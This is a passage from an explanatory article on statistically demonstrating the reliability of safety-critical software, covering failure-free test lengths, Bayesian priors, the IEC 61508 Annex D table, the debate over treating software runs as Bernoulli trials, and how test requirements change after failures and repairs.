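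With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 1/(n + 2), the estimate that Miller and colleagues give. After 4,602 successes it is 1/4,604, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. This is also the probability of a failure on the next demand. It is above the observed failure proportion of zero and less than a quarter of the 99% bound.

The two approaches require almost the same number of demands here, differing by only one, but they support different statements. The Bayesian assessor can say that the pfd is below 10⁻³ with 99% probability, if the uniform prior fairly describes what was known beforehand. It would not do so in the example of 1,000 programs. An assessor who knew the mix would use it as the prior, and would conclude that a program that had passed the test had only a 50% chance of meeting the requirement.

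Littlewood and Wright use the uniform prior to represent ignorance. This prior is pessimistic because it makes a pfd above 0.5 and one below 0.5 equally likely, and before testing it gives the program only a 0.1% chance of meeting a limit of 10⁻³. An assessor with evidence from development or earlier products can choose a different prior, and may then need more or fewer demands.

### The next thousand demands

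A plant operator cares less about the pfd than about whether the system will fail during its life. If the pfd were known, the chance of no failure in the next m demands would be (1 − p)ᵐ. Since it is not known, the assessor averages this chance over the posterior:

P(no failure in the next m demands) = ∫ (1 − p)ᵐ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. After 4,602 successes, the chance of surviving another 1,000 demands is 4,603/5,603, or 82%. There is still an 18% chance of at least one failure. Over the next 500 demands the chance is about 10%, and over the next 46 it is about 1%. Over the next 4,603 it is exactly one half. In general, a clean run of any length makes a second run of the same length about an even bet.

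Whether 18% is alarming depends on how often demands occur. Over a 40-year life, a plant that needs a trip once every two years would have about 20 demands, and the chance of at least one failure among them is 20/4,623, or 0.4%. With a demand every week, it would have about 2,080, and the chance would be 31%.

Simpler calculations give very different answers. If the assessor takes the observed failure rate of zero as the true pfd, the predicted chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands is zero. If the assessor takes the bound of 10⁻³ as the true pfd, the chance is 63%. Littlewood and Wright call using the bound this way dangerously misleading, because it ignores the 1% chance that the pfd is larger. The bound alone does not show how much larger the pfd could be. If that whole 1% were assigned to a program that failed on every demand, the chance of failure on the next demand would be 0.99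 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1%, eleven times the requirement. A long run of successes excludes that extreme case, but the prior still determines how the 1% is spread above the bound. With the uniform prior, nearly all of it lies below 2 × 10⁻³, which is why the 63% is much too pessimistic in this calculation.

Littlewood and Wright prefer to state the requirement as a prediction, such as a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. A program that has never failed needs the same 4,602 successful demands to meet this requirement. The two kinds of requirement require different numbers of demands only after a failure has occurred.

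### The table in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable equipment, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a tenfold range of pfd. Annex D of Part 7, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), applies the shortcuts 3/p and 4.6/p to each level. The annex is guidance and is not binding.

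| Level | Range of pfd | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The annex has corresponding figures for continuous operation, from 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 to 3 billion for SIL 4 at 95% confidence.

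The figures correspond to the strict end of each range. A run of 4,600 failure-free demands gives 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³, a tenth of the 10⁻² that SIL 2 allows. Ladkin's 2015 table uses the lenient end, so its figures are ten times lower, with only 460 demands for SIL 2. Both tables use the formula correctly, but an engineer who doesn't notice which end a table uses may run ten times too many tests, or ten times too few if the plant's safety analysis assumed the strict end. It is safer to calculate n from the pfd that the plant needs than to look it up by SIL.

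Littlewood and Strigini (2022) object in a footnote to *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that the table contains two-sided intervals, although a user only wants to know that the pfd is small enough. The table's ranges do have two ends, but its numbers of demands come from the one-sided formula. A two-sided 99% interval would leave 0.5% in each tail and need 5.3/p demands.

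Annex D lists five conditions for the demand formula. Each supports a particular step of the derivation.

| Condition | Its place in the derivation |
|---|---|
| The test demands have the same distribution as demands in service | The p in (1 − p)ⁿ is then the pfd in real use, and not the failure probability for some other mix of demands |
| The test runs are independent with respect to the cause of a failure | The tester can multiply the n probabilities together |
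| An adequate mechanism detects any failure | "No failure seen" means the same as "no failure" |
| There are more than 100 test cases | The tester can replace −ln(1 − p) with p |
| No failure occurs | The probability of the result contains only factors of 1 − p |

The fourth condition matters least. With 100 successes, the shortcut gives a 95% bound of 0.0300 and the exact formula gives 0.0295, so the approximation is slightly conservative. A tester with fewer demands can use the exact formula. The first three conditions need evidence about the plant, the software and the oracle that further testing cannot supply.

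The annex also lets engineers count past operation in place of tests, and add together the demands met at several sites. The software version must be identical at all of them, the operational profiles must be similar, and the system for reporting failures must be effective. The two invented plants show why the profiles must be similar. Plant A has a 26% chance of meeting 4,603 demands without failure. If it did, and plant B's engineers relied on that record, they would claim a pfd below 10⁻³ for a system whose pfd is three times that limit.

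### The objection that software is not hardware

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject this reasoning for most software. They argue that engineers can use statistics for mechanical parts because corrosion, fatigue and manufacturing variations cause failures at well-understood rates, but that software has no such mechanisms. They say engineers have wrongly treated program runs as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with a constant probability of failure. They recommend formal verification instead, which checks programs mathematically. Both work for British companies in safety-critical software, and Tudor's company sells a formal verification tool.

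As the first section explained, the randomness comes from the demands, not from wear. If a part wore out during the test, p would rise from one demand to the next and the formula would no longer hold. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* contrasts the constant pfd of a Bernoulli process with the average pfd that IEC 61508 defines mainly for hardware, which involves repair times and periodic proof tests. Daniels and Tudor make a stronger argument against assuming a constant probability of failure, and they support it with examples.

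In one example, a program adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. The first 65,535 runs are certain to succeed, but the next is certain to fail because the counter wraps around to zero and causes a wrong output. A long failure-free record therefore does not help predict the next run.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. A trial needs a fixed starting state, an input that triggers it and a definite outcome. A program that inherits a counter from its previous run has no fixed starting state. Programmers normally reset the memory before each run of such a function, and a reactor shutdown device that does so after every trip has a fixed starting state. If the counter does survive from one demand to the next, testers can treat its value as part of the demand, as Strigini and Littlewood advised in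 their 1997 manual, and draw it at random. If all 65,536 values are equally likely, the pfd is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, well within a requirement of 10⁻³. The mistake in the example is to start every test from zero and then treat the runs as independent.

Daniels and Tudor also imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it accumulates 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and fails the next day. They say that this record would have created a high degree of confidence that the software was correct. Ladkin answers that the date is an input to this program and that no statistical model gives confidence about an input not yet encountered. Littlewood and Strigini call not sampling the dates a textbook mistake. If the testers instead drew dates at random from a four-year cycle of 1,461 days, a test of 4,603 demands would have a 96% probability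 of including a 29 February.

Even the flawed record supports less than Daniels and Tudor suggest, and it never justified the claim that the program was correct. The formula gives a 99% bound of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour for 35,040 failure-free hours, or more than one failure a year. If the leap-day breakdown counts as one failure every four years, the true rate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is below the bound.

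A program can keep some data from earlier inputs and still have its demands treated as independent trials. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, discuss a function that acts when a temperature rises too fast, and so has to store earlier readings. They split it into a part that calculates the rate of rise and a part that responds once the rate crosses a limit. The second part needs no memory, so its responses can count as independent trials. More generally, if a program returns to a known state at intervals, all the inputs between one reset and the next can together count as one demand.

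Daniels and Tudor are right that a million copies running for one hour each are not the same evidence as one copy running for a million hours, because the short runs cannot reveal a fault that takes two hours to develop. Evidence for a protection system is counted in demands, so 4,603 demands on one computer are equivalent to one demand on each of 4,603 identical computers, provided that every demand starts from the right state and lasts as long as a real one.

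### Inputs that nobody lists

Some programs contain modes that ordinary users never see, and Daniels and Tudor point out that a program that enters one by accident stops doing its job. Ladkin and Littlewood describe the same danger in critical software that has a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. A customer who studies the operating records may not know that the combination exists. If it occurs in one demand in 500 at the new site, the pfd there is at least 2 × 10⁻³, however many demands the software has handled without failure elsewhere. In another of their cases, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

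The replies do not answer this objection, because a random test gives no evidence about circumstances that the profile leaves out. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the past and future distributions of inputs must be identical, whereas under Annex D they need only be similar when engineers rely on operating experience. Taken literally, their condition would rule out almost every real test, since testers never know a profile exactly. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) take a more practical approach and derive a bound for a system whose test and operational profiles differ.

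Ladkin and Littlewood also object to "plugging in the numbers". Typically, a client has logged 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to claim SIL 3 for a function that runs on it. The only plausible trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, including every input and its timing, and hardly any such sequence will ever occur twice. The Linux kernel does not start from a fixed state, because it leaves some memory uncleared to seed its random-number generator. Yet Annex D describes its method as particularly suitable for operating systems.

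They add that future use would have to repeat the logged sequences exactly, which is stricter than necessary. The formula requires past and future runs to come from the same distribution, and a test with simulated pipe breaks can meet that condition even if no crack size occurs twice. The client's difficulty is showing that years of uncontrolled use by other people amount to a random sample of use in the new application.

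Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that engineers cannot simply look up a number in Annex D. In a 2022 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, he accepted that the statistical techniques often have prerequisites that are hard to assure in practice (Ladkin, 2022, *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*). Daniels and Tudor accept in turn that the Bernoulli assumption may hold in particular cases, such as a software interlock that stores nothing between uses.

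### How much software qualifies

The disagreement is then largely about how common such cases are. On the same mailing list, Jones, in *Two Preprints*, defended Daniels and Tudor on the grounds that a realistic program contains many mistakes, each with its own probability of causing a failure, while a Bernoulli process suits coin tosses and very simple systems. But the formula still holds for a program with many faults, because the program has one overall probability of failure on a demand drawn at random from a fixed profile, however many faults it contains. For the same reason, the formula also holds when faults cluster in a few components, as Daniels and Tudor observed they do. Clustering would matter after a failure, when an assessor has to decide how many more faults to expect nearby.

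Jones quotes another engineer, who argued that only outrageously simple software meets the conditions, and that software that simple does not need statistical evaluation. The first claim is too strong. The conditions concern how the program starts and how demands reach it, so a large program that resets after every demand satisfies them more easily than a small one that never resets. The second claim does not follow, because a short program can still contain a mistyped pressure limit.

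Littlewood and Strigini defend the assumptions specifically for reactor protection. Demands on such a system may be a year apart, so one outcome is unlikely to affect the next, and p should stay roughly constant for some time. They cite Sizewell B, where testers eventually demonstrated the required pfd of 10⁻³ with high confidence. For systems that do not meet the assumptions, they point to a large literature on models that do not assume a constant p. They agree with Daniels and Tudor that no feasible test can demonstrate the extremely low failure rates expected of aircraft software.

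For aircraft, Daniels and Tudor trust the development standard DO-178C and its predecessor. They cite nearly 30 years of service in which no passenger aircraft was lost because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements. They also say that DO-178C rejects statistical techniques, but the passage they quote about methods that do not inspire confidence concerns predictions from development metrics, such as program structure and the rate at which developers find defects, and not failure-free tests on random demands.

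Littlewood and Strigini answer that 30 years of safe flying is an informal statistical argument. To use it for a new aircraft, someone would have to show that most earlier systems achieved the required failure rate because they followed the standard, then estimate the chance that the next system will do the same. They consider this estimate legitimate evidence that an assessor could combine with a failure-free test record, but expect that on its own it would leave too high a chance of a catastrophic failure during an aircraft type's lifetime.

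## Why no failure is allowed, and what follows one

Statistically, a single failure need not end a test. If a program fails once in 6,636 random demands, the 99% confidence bound on its pfd is 10⁻³, the same as after 4,603 demands without a failure. Two failures in 8,403 demands or ten in 20,140 also give this bound. If the pfd is p, the chance of no failures in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of exactly one is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because the failure could come on any of the n demands. Testers who allow one failure need the smallest n for which these two chances add up to no more than 0.01 when p = 0.001.

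Even so, acceptance tests for safety systems normally allow no failures. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2022), by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, gives the example of about 50,000 tests "with no failure" to support a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence.

### Known faults and changed programs

A failure during the test reveals a fault to the supplier and the regulator, along with at least one accident in which the fault matters. Littlewood and Wright argue that nobody could license a safety-critical system with a known fault, even if the statistics showed that it met its pfd requirement. An operator has to accept some risk from undiscovered faults, but would struggle after an accident to defend leaving in a fault that the programmers could have removed.

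The formulas assume a constant pfd, but removing the fault changes the program and is meant to change its pfd. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software requires engineers to check whether earlier operating experience still applies after a fault is corrected. In the reactor case that Littlewood and Wright describe, the regulator would count only the failure-free demands since the last repair. A result of one failure in 6,636 demands therefore helps a supplier only if the fault stays in the program, which the regulator would not accept.

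A failure-free test is also the shortest test for a given claim. At a pfd of 10⁻³ and 99% confidence, each of the first ten allowed failures adds between about 1,400 and 2,000 demands to the test. Allowing failures mainly helps suppliers whose programs are adequate but imperfect. The program at plant A, with a pfd of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, has a 26% chance of passing the failure-free test of 4,603 demands and a 43% chance of passing the test of 6,636 demands that allows one failure.

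### Sequential tests that allow failures

In a sequential test, the testers decide after each result whether to accept the program, reject it or continue testing. The standard version, the probability ratio sequential test, compares an acceptable failure probability with an unacceptable one and stops when the results favor one of them strongly enough. The customer and supplier have to agree on both probabilities and on the risks of rejecting an acceptable program and accepting an unacceptable one.

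Tal, McCollin and Bendell, in *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems*, object that a safety customer specifies only an unacceptable probability of failure and the risk of accepting a program that has it. They propose a test that needs only those two numbers and a deadline. For a pfd of 10⁻³, a 5% risk and time for 6,300 demands, the program passes as soon as it has handled 2,995 demands with no failure, 4,742 with one or 6,294 with two. A third failure ends the test. In 100 simulated test histories, a program with half the permitted pfd passed 47% of the time, compared with 8% under a shortened version of the standard test.

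Tal and colleagues say that their method limits the risk of accepting a program whose failure probability is exactly at the limit to 5%, but 11% of such programs passed in their own simulation. Each of the three passing points would carry a 5% risk on its own, but the program gets three chances to pass. It has a 5.0% chance of passing at 2,995 demands, a further 2.6% at 4,742 and 1.8% at 6,294, or 9.4% in all. To keep the total risk at 5%, testers would have to make each stage longer.

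When a failure occurs, their testers can continue testing, or repair the program and start again from zero, on the grounds that the repaired version is a different product. They also suggest testing the old and repaired versions side by side, to raise the chance that one passes before the deadline. This gives the supplier more attempts, each of which is another chance for an inadequate program to pass.

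### Repeating the same test after each repair

The proposal in the reactor case was similar. After a failure and a repair, the system would count as new and would have to pass the original test. Littlewood and Wright show that this rule can be too lenient, although it looks conservative because the supplier gets no credit for the demands the program handled before it failed.

An unrepaired program that repeatedly takes a 4,603-demand test will eventually pass unless it fails on every demand. A program with a pfd at the limit of 10⁻³ has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt. Its chance of having passed is about 10% after ten attempts and about 50% after 69. A program that is repaired after each failure has nearly the same chances if the repairs remove only tiny faults.

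The rule also doesn't account for the possibility that a program failed early in the test because the developers worked badly or the design is too complex. One repair would correct neither problem. Littlewood and Wright extend the argument to a supplier who scraps the system and builds another. If the same team builds it, the first system's failure should lower expectations for the second, and it may also show that the problem is hard.

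### Adding up demands and failures

Littlewood and Wright's alternative is to calculate a new test length after each failure, using everything observed so far. They start from the uniform prior described in the previous section. Each success multiplies the density at p by 1 − p, and each failure multiplies it by p. After j failures in N demands, the posterior density is therefore proportional to

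pʲ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ.

This expression depends on the numbers of successes and failures but not on their order. For each number of failures, the assessor can therefore work out in advance how many demands in total would give a 99% probability that the pfd is below 10⁻³. The totals are 4,602 demands with no failure, 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two. The classical totals are each one higher. When a failure occurs, the assessor subtracts the demands already run from the new total, and the repaired program must handle the remaining demands without failing. This can be called the bound rule, because it aims at an upper limit on the pfd.

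If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired program has to handle 6,635 − 1,000 = 5,635 more, about a thousand more than the original test. If it then fails again 2,000 demands later, it has to handle another 8,402 − 3,000 = 5,402. A failure on the first demand raises the next test to 6,634 demands. If the first failure comes on the 2,033rd demand, the next test is exactly as long as the original, and if it comes on the 4,602nd, the next test is only 2,033 demands long.

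The calculation assumes that the repair leaves the pfd unchanged. Littlewood and Wright defend this assumption because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed. Plant B's program, for example, has a pfd of 0.00305, of which the mistyped pressure limit contributes 0.003 and the pump fault 0.00005. Repairing the pressure limit would cut the pfd by a factor of about 60, while repairing the pump fault would cut it by less than 2%. A single failure does not show how much the fault behind it contributed, so the only safe assumption is that the repair did not lower the pfd.

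### The stricter rule based on future demands

Two programs can satisfy the bound rule and still differ in how likely they are to fail. The posterior mean probability of failure per demand is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ after 4,602 failure-free demands and 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ after 6,635 demands with one failure, although the 99% bound is the same. The chance of at least one failure in the next 46 demands is 1.0% for the first program and 1.4% for the second.

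The kind of requirement that Littlewood and Wright prefer, such as a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without failure, is therefore harder to meet after a failure. After N successes, the chance of no failure in the next m demands was (N + 1)/(N + m + 1). With one failure among the N demands it becomes

N/(N + m) × (N + 1)/(N + m + 1).

There are now two factors, so each must be about 0.995 for the product to reach 0.99. N must therefore be about twice as large, and the exact total is 9,229. Each further failure adds another factor and requires about 4,600 more demands.

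| Failures so far | Total demands under the bound rule | Total for a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands | Total for an 82% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 | 19,852 |

If the program fails on the 1,000th demand, the 46-demand prediction rule requires 8,229 more demands, compared with 5,635 under the bound rule. If it fails on the last demand of the original test, the prediction rule still requires another 4,627. Littlewood and Wright prove that under the prediction rule each new test is longer than the one before, provided that the prediction covers more than one demand.

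Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction rule partly because it deals directly with future performance. It also counts every failed test as evidence against the system, whereas under the bound rule a late failure leads to an easier test than the one the program has just failed. The drawback is a long test campaign, since a program that fails twice needs about three times as many demands as one that never fails.

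The results for continuously running software are almost the same, with hours in place of demands. For a failure rate of 10⁻³ per hour, the bound rule requires 4,605 hours with no failure or 6,638 hours with one. The corresponding prediction rule requires 9,234 hours with one failure.

Testers who do not run the demands in random order have to finish all of them before applying either rule. In the reactor case, it was convenient to generate all 4,602 demands beforehand and run them in batches, for example all the pipe breaks together. If the testers stopped at the first failure, the demands run so far would not be a random sample, because some batches would be complete and others not yet started. If one of the 4,602 demands fails, the bound rule requires another 2,033, and if one of those fails, a further 1,767.

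### Repairs that make the program worse

A repair can fail to remove the fault. This does little harm to the calculation, which already assumes an unchanged pfd, and programmers would normally discover it by running the failed demand again. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any size, and fear of this was the original reason for treating the repaired system as new. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their model leaves out this possibility, since it assumes one true pfd throughout, and they expect that a model which included it would be more conservative than either of their rules.

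The two rules nevertheless offer different protection against a bad repair. Suppose that a program fails on the 4,602nd demand and the repair leaves it with a pfd of 10⁻³. Under the bound rule, it must handle 2,033 more demands without failure, and has a 13% chance of doing so. Under the prediction rule, it must handle 4,627, and the chance is 1%. If the pfd is instead 2 × 10⁻³, the chances are 1.7% and about 0.01%. After a late failure, the bound rule is therefore weaker against bad repairs than the regulator's plan of repeating the original test. The prediction rule is never weaker than that plan, because its next test is always longer than the original, so a regulator who regards the repaired program as completely new can also accept the result.

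Later work on conservative Bayesian inference approaches the problem as one of replacing an old system with a new one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes research from 2020 on a system that replaces an older one when evidence suggests that it is no worse. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) mentions an extension to more general arguments that a system has improved. A repaired program can be seen as a replacement for the faulty one, but the assessor still needs evidence that the repair did no harm. That evidence has to come from examining the change and testing the new version, because the old version's record does not cover the new code.

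### What happens without the uniform prior

All these totals also depend on the uniform prior, which is more specific than it looks. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) recalculated the prediction rule using conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and accepts the worst conclusion compatible with them. Their assessor gives each of three pfd ranges the probability it has under the uniform prior, to keep the comparison fair, but does not say how that probability is spread within the range.

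| Range of pfd | Probability before testing | Where the worst-case prior puts this probability, with no failures and a 46-demand prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | 0.0099% | 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁴ | 99.99% | about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

With these beliefs, a program must complete 46,861 demands without failure to support the 46-demand prediction, about ten times as many as under the uniform prior. The equivalent predictions for the next 500 and 1,000 demands require 49,322 and 51,882 failure-free demands, compared with 4,602 for each under the uniform prior.

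The difference comes from the last row of the table. The uniform prior spreads its 99.99% evenly between 10⁻⁴ and 1, so nearly all of it lies above a pfd of 0.01. Programs that bad would almost certainly fail within 1,000 demands, so a short run of successes practically rules them out. The worst-case prior puts all 99.99% at 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. A program with that pfd has a 1.1% chance of failing in the next 46 demands, just over the 0.99% allowed, and about a one-in-three chance of surviving 4,602 demands. The testers have to continue until a failure-free run that long is unlikely enough for such a program to outweigh the initial odds of 10,000 to 1.

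Few assessors would be 99.99% sure that the pfd of a carefully developed protection system exceeds 10⁻⁴. If an assessor thought the pfd equally likely to be above or below 10⁻⁴, and had no other beliefs about it, the same worst-case calculation would require only about 2,400 failure-free demands to support the 46-demand prediction. So 46,861 is not a new standard for acceptance tests, but it does show that the 4,602 in Littlewood and Wright's calculation depends on how the uniform prior spreads probability within the ranges, and the assessor has no evidence for that spread.

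Failures raise the worst-case totals further. After two failures, the 46-demand prediction needs 75,760 demands in total, compared with 13,855 under the uniform prior. For some beliefs, no amount of further testing is enough after a single failure. In the worst case, the programs in the lowest range are perfect, so a failure rules them out. Those in the middle range all have the highest pfd in that range, so however long the program then runs without failing, the assessor can never conclude that its pfd is below that value. If that value is above about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, no amount of failure-free testing can support the prediction of 46 failure-free demands.

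An assessor who states only two ranges is worse off still. The assessor who gave even odds to a pfd below 10⁻⁴ could accept a program after 2,400 successes, but one failure would reduce the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, and no later successes could raise it. In the worst case, every program in the lower range is perfect, which the failure disproves, and the rest fail on almost every demand. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, because the stated beliefs permit this worst case. To make any claim after a failure, the assessor needs evidence for a middle range, where the program is very reliable but not perfect.

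## How much reliability testing can show, and what earlier evidence adds

A few thousand failure-free demands can support a pfd of 10⁻³, but some requirements are far stricter. Aviation rules require fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour from an airliner's critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this figure reasonable because, if a system just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. However, they argue that nobody can show, before an aircraft enters service, that its complex software meets the requirement.

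### An even chance of surviving as long again

Their argument starts with a program that runs continuously and fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. To represent an assessor with no prior knowledge, they give every rate equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the posterior density of λ is then t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving t hours, e^(−λt), over this density gives

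P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t + t₀),

with the integral running from 0 to infinity. This is the uniform-prior result for demands with hours in their place. A program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of running for a million. For an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, it must already have run for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years.

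Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers always know something about a program they have built. They therefore use gamma distributions, a flexible family of priors, to work out what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude from a failure-free 1,000-hour test that the median time to failure is 10⁶ hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before any testing, and another gives it 49.9%. The test raises these chances to 50%, a gain of at most about four percentage points.

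Passing a test that everybody expected the program to pass cannot change beliefs much, whether or not those beliefs are modelled with gamma distributions. By Bayes' rule, the chance of surviving another million hours after passing the test is the earlier chance of surviving both the test and those hours, divided by the earlier chance of passing. The assessor who started at 45.8% gave the program a 91.7% chance of passing, and 0.458/0.917 is 0.50. An assessor who gave it only an even chance of passing would have needed an initial belief of just 25% to reach the same 50%, but few suppliers would submit such a program for a safety-critical job.

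### Test times in years

In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion with classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the chance of failure on a 10-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, the first failure would come after 1.1 million years of testing with one copy, 114,000 years with ten copies, as many as most budgets allow, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

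Programs that rarely receive an input are easier to test. A flight-control program reads its inputs about ten times a second, or 360,000 times in a 10-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program received only one input a month and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, testing it to the same requirement would take 16 days. They warn that slow systems usually need longer for each input, and that checking the answers also takes time. A reactor protection system, for example, receives few demands, but testers must simulate an accident for each one.

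Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that the protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a pfd of 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the whole protection system at Sizewell B. Demonstrating 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion failure-free demands. If each demand took a minute, one computer would need about 8,800 years, but 10,000 computers would finish within a year. Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computers have made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted, because an oracle that misses one kind of failure will miss it every time.

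Testers could also try to learn from the failures they find and repair. Reliability growth models fit a trend to the times between failures and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement, and waiting for the 23rd to cause a failure would take 340,000 years. For five other programs, the wait would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Large faults tend to cause failures first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less.

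### Process, similar products and diverse versions

Suppliers often point to their development method, which may have worked on every earlier project. Littlewood and Strigini treat each project as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, where success means that the product met its very strict requirement. An assessor who starts with no knowledge of that chance and sees n successes in n projects should give the next project a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. Ten successes give 92%, which leaves one chance in twelve that the new product falls short. Even 92% is probably too high, because nobody could have tested the ten earlier products long enough to know that they met their requirements.

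A supplier may also argue from similar products, but engineers have no accepted measure of similarity. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether an automatic landing system resembles a fly-by-wire system, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, assume that such doubts have been settled and calculate how much the similar products then add. The earlier products help, but less than testing the new one. If three earlier products have each handled 10⁷ demands without failure, a fourth from the same family has, with broad priors, only about a 75% chance of doing the same. If the fourth has itself handled 10⁷ demands without failure, its chance of handling another 10⁷ is about 94% to 96%, and the record of the other three raises this to about 98% or 99%.

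Improving a trusted product in small steps works well for many machines, because engineers can test each redesigned part and show that it is better than the old one. But in some large software systems, reliability levels off after many repairs, and the next repair is as likely to reduce it as to improve it.

Another proposal is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two fail on the same input. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and runs once a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions fail independently, the system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If they don't, the probability could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

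Experiments have contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Some inputs are hard for every programmer, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Strigini accept that several versions are usually more reliable than one, but the gain is smaller than independence would imply and varies from project to project.

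Testers also cannot establish that very reliable versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and two fail together once in 10⁷ hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independent failures would calculate a system failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

### Proof and other changes since 1993

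Littlewood and Strigini doubted mathematical proofs of correctness because people and proof software make mistakes, and because a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet.

That judgment is out of date. In 2009 a research team published a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. Salako and Muhammad cite this work among the kinds of evidence that can shape an assessor's beliefs. Having a computer check every step makes a mistake in the reasoning much less likely, but the specification can still fail to match reality. If the specification of the invented protection program gave the pressure limit as 145 units instead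 of 150, a flawless proof would confirm that the program trips at 145.

An assessor who wants to express trust in proofs as a probability also needs data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects such data. They were astonished that engineers still disagreed about what reliability to claim for a system built with the practices that IEC 61508 recommends for a given safety integrity level.

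Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that their 1993 paper sets no fixed pfd below which testing is useless, because what testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Many authors cite the paper for such a limit, for example 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and the misreading persists. In a mailing-list discussion, one engineer wrote that the paper rules out statistical evidence for SIL 2 to SIL 4, which Jones (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, disputed. The engineer's claim is too strong for a protection system, since about 460 failure-free demands give 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻², which is all that SIL 2 requires.

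If testing cannot support a requirement, the plant's designers can sometimes relax it by adding a second safety system. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that this happened during the licensing of Sizewell B. The computerized protection system originally needed a pfd of 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. A review then found that 10⁻³ was sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the computer and engineers could claim higher reliability for it.

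### Conservative Bayesian inference

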